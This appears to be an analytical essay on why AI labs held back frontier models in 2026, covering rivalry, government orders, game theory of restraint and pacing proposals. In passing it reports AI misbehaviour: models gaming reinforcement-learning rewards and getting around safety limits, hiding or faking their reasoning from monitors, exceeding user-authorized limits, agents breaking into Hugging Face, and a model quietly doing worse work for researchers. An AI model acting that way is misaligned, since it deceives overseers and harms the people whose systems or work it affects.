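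The leak happened when a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system exposed about 3,000 unpublished files, including draft blog posts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, Anthropic described the model in the drafts as "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. The company also planned to start with a small group of customers who would test the model's uses in cybersecurity. Cost and safety were therefore both part of the release plan before the leak.

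The security expert Bruce Schneier suggested that limited capacity was a reason Anthropic held back Mythos. He said the company was struggling to meet demand for its coding agent and could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this suspicion had grown by May, as outside analysis suggested that Mythos was less of an advance than Anthropic had claimed and the company's services kept having reliability problems. Anthropic said safety was its only reason.

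Copying may have been another reason. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga notes that the accusation hasn't been tested in court, and that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data. Labs lose billions building models that open-weight developers then distill, according to *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* in Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter. iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики* cites a Bloomberg article reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun to share information on how to stop this. A lab that sells a model only to a few companies it knows faces much less risk from fraudulent accounts.

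Restricting access can also be good for business. Waters, in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, points out that a software company whose product Mythos has checked can offer its customers a reassurance that its competitors can't. If access matters that much, a lab could charge a lot for it. Scarcity also helps a lab argue that its models aren't interchangeable with its rivals', which matters when it is about to sell shares. Waters doesn't claim that this was Anthropic's motive, and he notes that Anthropic gave out $100 million in credits for customers to test their software with the model. He concludes that outsiders can't tell self-interest from caution.

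Anthropic's releases in June are weak evidence that it restricted Mythos Preview in April for safety reasons. On June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to approved organizations. Fear of copying now seems less likely to have been the main reason for the April restriction, because Fable 5 has most of the coding and reasoning ability that a copier wants. Anthropic kept restricting the abilities most useful to attackers, which is what we would expect if its motive was safety. Limited computing capacity may still explain part of the wait, since Anthropic had two months to make its models cheaper to run.

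OpenAI made its next general release, GPT-5.5, on April 23, within those two months. It was probably the model codenamed "Spud". OpenAI had finished Spud's main training around the time of the Mythos leak, according to SmarterX, and Altman had told staff to expect a "very strong model" within weeks. GPT-5.5 made a jump in AISI's hacking tests similar to Mythos Preview's. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that people widely considered it level with Claude Opus 4.7, the best model Anthropic was then selling to the public.

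Anthropic therefore had a stronger model in reserve when a rival caught up with the one it was selling. In theory, a lab in that position should release the stronger model, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, about seven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. But the leaked drafts show that Anthropic had always meant to widen access, so it may well have released Fable 5 then even without pressure from OpenAI.

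Anthropic has kept the full model restricted, although more people can now get it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released together on November 9 at the same price, as one underlying model with different safeguards. Organizations can get Mythos 5.2 by passing a verification program for cybersecurity or the life sciences, and Claude Enterprise customers can use it through a security product. Seven months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still did not offer the general public a model without those safeguards, and no rival's launch had changed that.

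Anthropic limited more than Fable 5's hacking ability. In the summer, AI researchers found that the model was quietly doing worse work for them, and Anthropic responded by making the limit visible, according to *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to the company and gives few details. If the account is right, the public model was weakest where it would have been most useful to competitors. *A Fable about the future of power*, in the newsletter Transformer, calls deciding who gets frontier models "a new form of power", though it also points out problems with a government forcing a company to sell to its competitors.

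### Orders from Washington

Shortly after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who wasn't an American citizen. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column, calls the order impossible to carry out because many of the Anthropic employees working on the models are foreigners. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all users worldwide. Tunguz describes a narrower shutdown, with three weeks without service abroad. After negotiations, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 came back only for particular partners, who had to accept strict terms.

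The best public model from OpenAI's closest competitor had just gone off the market, and OpenAI planned a broad launch of its own finished model, GPT-5.6. The White House asked OpenAI to release the model in stages instead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Altman told staff about the request at a company meeting (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*). By June 27 OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 only to what it called a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*).

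OpenAI apparently wanted to sell GPT-5.6 and the government held it back, so its staged release is not an example of one lab copying another's caution. The staged release seems to have lasted weeks rather than months, since by mid-July GPT-5.6 had a list price and Artificial Analysis had ranked it against Kimi K3.

Willison (2026) posted a passage on June 26 in which Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, explains why labs find such delays painful. A lab earns back much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Every week of delay shortens that period. If a model would earn well for 26 weeks and a rival's next launch ends that period on a fixed date, a three-week delay costs the lab about 12% of the model's best earnings. Ball was working for OpenAI by September, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the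 need to earn back training costs explains why a lab with a finished model usually hurries to release it.

The argument is about models that a lab intends to sell. In April, Ball had expected the labs' best models to become less public than people were used to, because of limited computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety. Both of his predictions can be right if the labs rush to sell one model while keeping a stronger one to themselves.

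Rival governments can also hold back models at the same time. Business Standard relays reports that China's commerce ministry was meeting technology companies to discuss export bans on their best models. Critics of the American orders worried instead that Chinese labs would keep selling while American labs waited. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, warned that restricting access would endanger the United States' lead.

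### Astra's restricted abilities and the model OpenAI shelved

On September 1, OpenAI said its new GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety rules. It planned to release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI launched the model two days later. Anthropic had split Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in a similar way. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time, when a disaster involving one of their models would have been especially damaging.

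The two labs have kept the arrangement through later releases, but it doesn't always favor the vetted customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to its paying users in November with tighter safeguards than before, which the company admits also block some legitimate security research. Computer security professionals in OpenAI's Daybreak program had fewer restrictions but were still using older models, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports, and OpenAI gave no date for moving them to the new ones.

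Between these two launches, on September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorized. The next day OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertises on its *Release* page as "near-Astra intelligence" for some kinds of work at a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, another smaller model, on October 26, but it did not release Astra, the largest of that generation.

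After the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals kept releasing models. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder, which *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) calls Meta's first model at the frontier. Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2. None of these launches led OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2 and about seven weeks after the news about the earlier model.

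TecAdmin describes the launch as OpenAI's answer to Anthropic, and OpenAI did have Anthropic in mind. Its announcement compares the new model with Fable 5.2 on a set of legal tasks, so OpenAI must have tested Fable 5.2 in the eight days between the two launches. Anthropic had cut the price of its top model from $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens to $8 and $40, and OpenAI made the same cut. But a lab can't train and test a new flagship in eight days, so Fable 5.2 could have affected the launch date and perhaps the price, but not whether OpenAI had a model ready.

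OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered unsafe, is evidence that rivalry does not override every safety concern, at least for a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI had its own reason to be careful, since its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during the summer. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI than for a lab with nothing else to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was still one of the strongest public models.

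GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement. OpenAI says it speeds up AI research as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. Labs have the most to gain from keeping this ability to themselves, but OpenAI sold it to anyone with a paid subscription. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a lab will never sell a model that helps build AI. However, OpenAI had already announced results from a stronger model by then, so the sale doesn't show that it was offering its best model for this work.

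### Proofs from models nobody could buy

On September 8, five days after Astra went on sale, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes it as a historic breakthrough.

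Anthropic had stayed out of this kind of contest until then. In the spring, when an internal OpenAI model solved three more of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #162* that Anthropic had chosen not to show off its unreleased models in mathematics, which he considered a relative weak point for the company. By late November, according to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, with the help of a "research" version of Claude that the company hadn't released.

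Anthropic answered a rival's impressive result with one of its own, but customers still couldn't use either model. The OpenAI model that had helped with hundreds of proofs was still unreleased on November 24. If it was the model from September, OpenAI had held it back for at least eleven weeks by then, and had launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

Such announcements attract staff and investors. They may also weaken the pressure to release a model, because a lab can use them to show it is ahead without putting a product on sale. But a lab can't earn much from proofs, and results in mathematics don't show whether a model would be safe or affordable for millions of people to use.

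### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Mills reported in Axios on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates, and they described calls to stop training new models entirely, as well as the proposal to keep future ones in-house.

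The concerns were about control. Labs train their models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that pass a test. More capable models have become better at getting the reward without doing what the test was meant to measure, sometimes by getting around safety limits. Researchers also used to check the reasoning a model wrote before answering for signs of trouble. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people watching.

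OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It gave the example of delaying the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company said whether it would stop selling its best models.

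Mills's report is good evidence that the debate exists, but it contains very little about the models, with no test results and no estimate of how far ahead they were. Mills doesn't say how many of her sources worked at each company, how many employees held each view, or which executives agreed with them. Some of the people involved in the debate were outsiders. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that her article contains no reply from executives to the claim that they might put profit before safety. It also quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who said that people he knew at the labs had started to change their minds in June. This gives some support from outside Mills's reporting, though Curran was describing his acquaintances.

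Employees who want a slowdown have a reason to talk to journalists, and those who don't may have kept quiet. Claims that a secret model is dangerously powerful can also work as advertising. Altman made that complaint about Anthropic, summing up its message as having built a bomb and offering to sell people a shelter. But the employees in Mills's account seem to be arguing against their employers' commercial interest, since a company that takes their advice gives up sales.

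Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models between November 9 and November 18, so they didn't appear to be retreating from the market. This doesn't contradict Mills's sources, who were talking about models their companies hadn't released. Labs would likely make such releases if they competed hard with the models they sell and kept stronger ones in-house, as in the earlier example of the lab that sells a level 12 model and keeps a level 14 one.

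Mills also says little about what either company would do if the other kept selling its models. That response would decide whether an internal-only policy could last. A lab that stopped releasing its best models would lose customers if its rival kept improving what it sold, but far fewer if both stopped.

### What the rivals' moves changed

The table sorts the episodes by what seems to have happened after the rival's move. Several of the entries are judgment calls.

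| What the lab held back | What a rival did | Time until wider access | Effect of the rival's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA chatbot, 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | 111 days after ChatGPT, in a lighter version | Shortened the hold |
| OpenAI's o3, January 2025 | DeepSeek published R1 | 86 days after R1 | None visible on o3, though OpenAI showed more of its smaller model's reasoning |
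| OpenAI's olympiad model, July 2025 | Google matched the result and sold a weaker version | Many months, with no clear end | Similar restraint |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, then released GPT-5.5 to everyone | 63 days, to Fable 5 with more safeguards | Similar restraint, then perhaps a shorter hold |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Anthropic's best models were off the market by government order | Apparently a few weeks | None visible, because the government set the pace |
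| Hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic kept Mythos models for approved customers | Still restricted in November | Similar restraint |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Google, Meta and Anthropic released new models | About seven weeks, to GPT-6.2 Astra | None visible, except perhaps on timing |
| OpenAI's proof-writing models, autumn 2026 | Anthropic presented a proof from its own unreleased model | Still unreleased on November 24 | Similar restraint |

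These cases don't establish that a rival's move caused a lab's response. There is no way to know when Google would have launched Bard if ChatGPT had not come out in 2022, and labs were also finishing safety work, adding computing power and dealing with the government at the time. "Similar restraint" also covers labs that acted alike for separate reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, may both have restricted their models' hacking abilities because they were worried about hackers, not because one was following the other.

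The table is also incomplete. It includes only cases where a lab announced its model, a journalist found out about it or somebody leaked the plans. It omits labs that kept a model for a year and never mentioned it, which makes rivalry look more effective than it is. It also omits labs that released a model as soon as it was ready, as would be expected when competition works best, and this makes rivalry look less effective than it is. There is no way to tell which omission matters more.

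Labs also act on what they expect their rivals to do. Altman told his staff about a strong new model weeks before its release, and news like that often gets out. If Anthropic released Fable 5.2 early because it expected GPT-6.2, then competition shortened the time Anthropic kept the model to itself, even though OpenAI had not yet released its own. The release dates alone would not reveal this.

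## How rivals could hold back together, with or without an agreement

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their models' hacking abilities, and both kept the models behind their best mathematical results in-house. They may have had separate reasons, but companies that compete for years can also hold back in parallel because each expects the others to retaliate if it stops holding back. Economists call this tacit coordination when there is no agreement.

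### Why restraint can last

In the earlier example of two labs, each earns 10 if both keep their models to themselves, 8 if both sell access, and 13 if it sells alone. Both sell if they choose only once, but if they choose again every quarter, each also has to think about how the other will respond.

Suppose both labs are keeping their models to themselves, and each would respond to a sale by the other by selling in every later quarter. A lab that starts selling earns 13 this quarter and 8 in each later quarter, instead of 10 every quarter. It gains 3 now and loses 2 every quarter after that.

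Later profits count for less than profits today. Let δ (delta) be what a dollar of next quarter's profit is worth to the lab now. A dollar two quarters away is worth δ², and so on, so a dollar in every future quarter is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Restraint lasts if the later losses are worth at least as much as the gain:

2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

This is true when δ is at least 0.6. The same steps work for any payoffs and give a general rule:

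δ ≥ (gain from defecting − gain from restraint) / (gain from defecting − gain after retaliation)

With payoffs of 13, 10 and 8, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. Most companies would meet it easily. If investors expect a return of about 13% a year, a dollar next quarter is worth about 97 cents now, and a lab that starts selling gives up about 65 in future profits to gain 3.

Labs can hold back together without talking to each other, but restraint isn't the only stable outcome. If two labs each expect the other to sell access to its best systems, both sell every quarter, and the theory doesn't predict which outcome they will reach. Public statements about slowing down may therefore matter even if nobody makes a promise, because they change what labs expect of each other.

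### When the market changes quickly

The calculation assumes that the same labs will face the same choice next quarter. In AI, a breakthrough, a newcomer or a government order can change that choice completely. Suppose the market has a 60% chance of staying the same for a quarter, and past restraint no longer matters after a change. A lab then values next quarter's profit at 0.97 × 0.6, or 0.58. That is just below the 0.6 needed to make holding back worthwhile, so each lab does better by selling.

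This result is fragile, because a 62% chance of survival would be enough to reverse it, and so would growing profits. If the labs' profits grew by 10% in each quarter that the market survived, the figure would rise from 0.58 to 0.64, because a lab would have more to lose later. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but growth like that can't last for long, and it attracts new competitors.

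The time it takes a rival to respond has a larger effect. If the lab that sells has the market to itself for k quarters, restraint lasts only if δ^k is at least 0.6. With δ at 0.58, δ^k is 0.34 if the rival takes two quarters to respond and 0.83 if it takes a month. Labs could therefore hold back together even in a fast-changing market if each could respond within weeks. A lab can respond that quickly if it has a finished model in reserve, but not if it has to train one, so keeping models unreleased also makes it easier for labs to go on withholding them.

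Nobody knows how likely the market is to go a quarter without changing. The lead on Epoch AI's index has passed between companies about once a quarter. If these changes came at random, fewer than 40% of quarters would have none. But a new leader doesn't necessarily change what the labs expect of each other, so the chance that those expectations last a quarter is probably higher.

### Which conditions AI labs meet

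Economists have studied these problems mostly for prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, reviews the conditions that help companies collude without an agreement. Most of them apply equally to companies that hold back products.

Restraint is harder with more firms, because each gets a smaller share of the gains and could win more by breaking away. In the standard example, n identical firms share a market equally, and a firm that undercuts the others takes all of it until they respond. Restraint then requires a discount factor, δ, of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. If AI labs took a quarter to respond, with δ at 0.58, only two of them could hold back together. If they took a month, δ would be higher and all five frontier labs could.

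In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index, at least four months ahead of the other developers. The two could therefore hold back their very best models without anyone else's cooperation, but only until the others caught up.

Newcomers are a bigger problem for restraint. If established firms keep an ability off the market, a developer that offers it can win their customers. Open-weight developers were only about four to seven months behind the closed labs in 2026. They are hard to retaliate against because they have few sales to lose and can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. Ivaldi and colleagues call a firm that is unusually unwilling to join in restraint a "maverick". DeepSeek fits that description, and Meta might have fitted it when it was publishing the weights of its best models.

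Restraint is also less stable when one firm is much stronger, because the leader has more to gain by selling and less to fear from retaliation. Suppose a leader with a much better model would earn 10 under shared restraint, 16 by selling alone, and 9 after its rival responds with a weaker model. It would hold back only if δ were at least 0.86. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, innovation has a similar effect, because a firm that expects a big advance soon has less reason to maintain shared restraint if its rivals won't be able to do it much harm afterward.

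By these conditions, AI is a poor market for lasting tacit coordination. It changes quickly, newcomers are close behind, and the labs differ in strength and in how much they need the revenue. But only a couple of labs are at the very top, and each can see immediately what the others release, which makes coordination easier.

### What rivals can see

A lab can respond to a rival's breach only if it notices. Green and Porter (1984) studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms in their model hold back output to keep the price up, but each sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats by producing more, but also when demand is weak, so a low price doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

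If the firms never responded to a low price, every firm would cheat by raising its output. In Green and Porter's solution, the firms compete hard for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a set level, and then go back to holding output down. No firm cheats, because cheating would make a price war more likely, but price wars still break out when demand is weak enough. Restraint is therefore less profitable when the firms have poorer information about each other.

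Rivals are left in little doubt when a lab releases a model, because the lab announces the launch and publishes its prices, and they can test the model the same day. Partial releases are harder to detect, since a lab could quietly expand a private list from fifty customers to five thousand, or give one large customer early access under a confidentiality agreement. But customers tell others, and a lab has to tell people about a model to earn much from it.

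A lab can see when a rival releases a model, but when a rival releases nothing, the lab can't tell whether the rival has one to release. So a lab that holds back to match its rival may be giving up sales when the rival is giving up nothing. This makes holding back less attractive, though it doesn't make a breach harder to notice.

Training and internal use are much harder to observe. A rival might notice chip orders, new data centers, job changes or an impressive proof, but each has several possible explanations. Clear evidence of a breach might come only with the next release, perhaps three quarters later. In the example, that delay cuts the value of restraint to 0.58³, or about 0.2, far below the 0.6 required. Retaliation wouldn't undo the harm either, because the lab that broke the arrangement would keep what it had learned.

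Without an agreement or inspectors, labs could therefore hold back together more easily on releasing stronger models than on building or using them. That would be the worst combination for outsiders, because each lab would keep training better models and using them for its own research while none sold them. The labs would still compete, but over research that customers can't see or buy.

### The call to pace the frontier

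The labs have also openly discussed holding back. An open letter in July 2026 raised the subject of pacing, which means labs slowing the growth of AI capabilities together. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he thought a more capable group of agents could cause a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months.

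Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, not halting training.

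The evaluators are meant to solve the problem of secret training. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, because they would examine how labs train models as well as the finished models. Evaluators inside every lab might discover a breach in days instead of quarters, and labs could then hold back on training as easily as on releases.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". As in a repeated game, labs that slow down together keep their positions, while a lab that slows down alone loses ground. The idea raises antitrust problems because competitors who agree to compete less would give the same reason.

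Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between labs, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. He didn't want labs to wait for legislation, though, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

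His main rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan.

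Musk also said research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to give the public newly developed abilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Continuing research while withholding the results from the public is close to the combination labs could most easily sustain without inspectors. But Musk was describing a possibility, and the article doesn't say that SpaceXAI or anyone else planned to do it.

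Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Governments were less welcoming, and the labs didn't get the government referee they had asked for, at least at first. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and Senator Josh Hawley refused to support a waiver. China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

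### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all subscribers to those services in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The suit relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and three times their damages.

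Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so it doesn't prohibit tacit coordination. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that described companies behaving alike but gave too little reason to think they had agreed to do so. If labs withheld their models only because each feared retaliation, they probably wouldn't be breaking the law. But their public statements could be used as evidence that their similar behavior came from an agreement.

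The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei offered it in his essay and his rivals accepted it in their replies. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one showed that they meant to go ahead anyway. Stan notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that it doesn't accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns.

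The evidence for an agreement is weakest on what the companies supposedly agreed to. Altman promised to let in evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI can build or sell, and Musk wrote only three words. No public statement from September includes a date, a ceiling or a model that anyone promised not to train. Lehane's account of several weeks of joint work is stronger evidence of an arrangement, but it doesn't show that the work included limits on products.

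The companies can't rely on safety alone as a defense. In 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition between engineers would lead to unsafe buildings. Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so a trade group couldn't decide for itself that competition was too dangerous. The plaintiffs in *Buist* make much the same argument. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, only to their going ahead without either.

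An agreement not to use a technology can break EU competition law even if it doesn't involve prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An agreement between AI labs to keep finished models off the market would look quite similar, but an agreement to train more slowly until monitoring improves would be harder to compare.

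By late November the court doesn't seem to have ruled on whether there was an agreement. On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action by AI users, which matches the description of *Buist*. The ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the same case as the other defendants, and the company's request suggests that it saw some advantage in distancing itself from them.

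### The critics of self-regulation

Some critics object to the waiver without claiming that the labs have broken the law. Writing in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the request for a waiver "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares.

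A slowdown led by the front-runner would tend to protect its position. It could also raise every lab's profits, even if prices stayed the same. Dean Ball made his argument about release delays from the point of view of one lab, but the effect is reversed when the whole industry delays. If a model earns well for 26 weeks until a rival's next launch, and all the labs agree to launch six weeks later, each model earns well for 32 weeks, or 23% longer. The labs would also save some of the money they spend keeping up with each other.

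This means that a lab's support for pacing is weak evidence of its motives, especially if the pacing is joint. It doesn't show that Amodei's motive was commercial, because he would want the same policy if he were sincere. A rule that makes labs richer may still make AI safer.

### A common limit on training

In November OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that labs should compare their models by perplexity and set shared limits based on it. Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

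Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The usual version, log-perplexity, averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is common, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

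Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores on a set of code from inside the company, which The Vanguard USA (2026) lists:

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that he calls transformative |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to solve open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects but hasn't seen |

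He proposed that developers commit to staying above some common limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches a "certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He thinks that AI could help bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

In the repeated game, a common limit helps because every lab then knows what counts as a breach. Published scores also give each lab some idea of what the others have in-house. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's numbers "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the scores show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Labs rarely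 publish measurements of their own hidden systems. If every lab published such scores, outsiders could estimate hidden leads that the public tests miss.

The same transparency would make collusion easier, as Ivaldi and colleagues would expect. Labs that can see each other's hidden models can check that the others are holding back too, whether they are cooperating on safety or running a cartel.

But perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. Mint's *Explained* sets out several problems that Pachocki himself lists. Labs use different test sets and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Most importantly, it misses the large improvements from training models to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though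 OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

The scores may also be misleading for other reasons. OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the numbers don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord wondered whether the curve's whole shape came from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, but OpenAI admits it had little test data.

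A promise is also easy to break if nobody checks it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A lab could report its score on an easy test set, or not report its best model. By the end of November no other developer had publicly agreed to the limit.

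### Anthropic slows down alone

On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it would bring in evaluators but that any further pacing had to cover the whole industry. That is the position to expect from a company in a prisoner's dilemma. By the end of November, however, Anthropic had gone further on its own.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposes laws on five subjects: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and the pacing of the frontier. By then, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can be used for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law to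 require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A six-week delay matters in a close race. The top score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, and GPT-6 Astra was only 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected Anthropic to lose many customers because of the delay.

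*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, also reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If that is right, the company is withholding finished models as well as training more slowly. The same article lists four Gemini 4 models that Google had released since mid-October, so Google doesn't appear to have slowed down. If one lab holds back while its strongest rivals keep releasing models, the labs aren't coordinating their restraint, at least not successfully.

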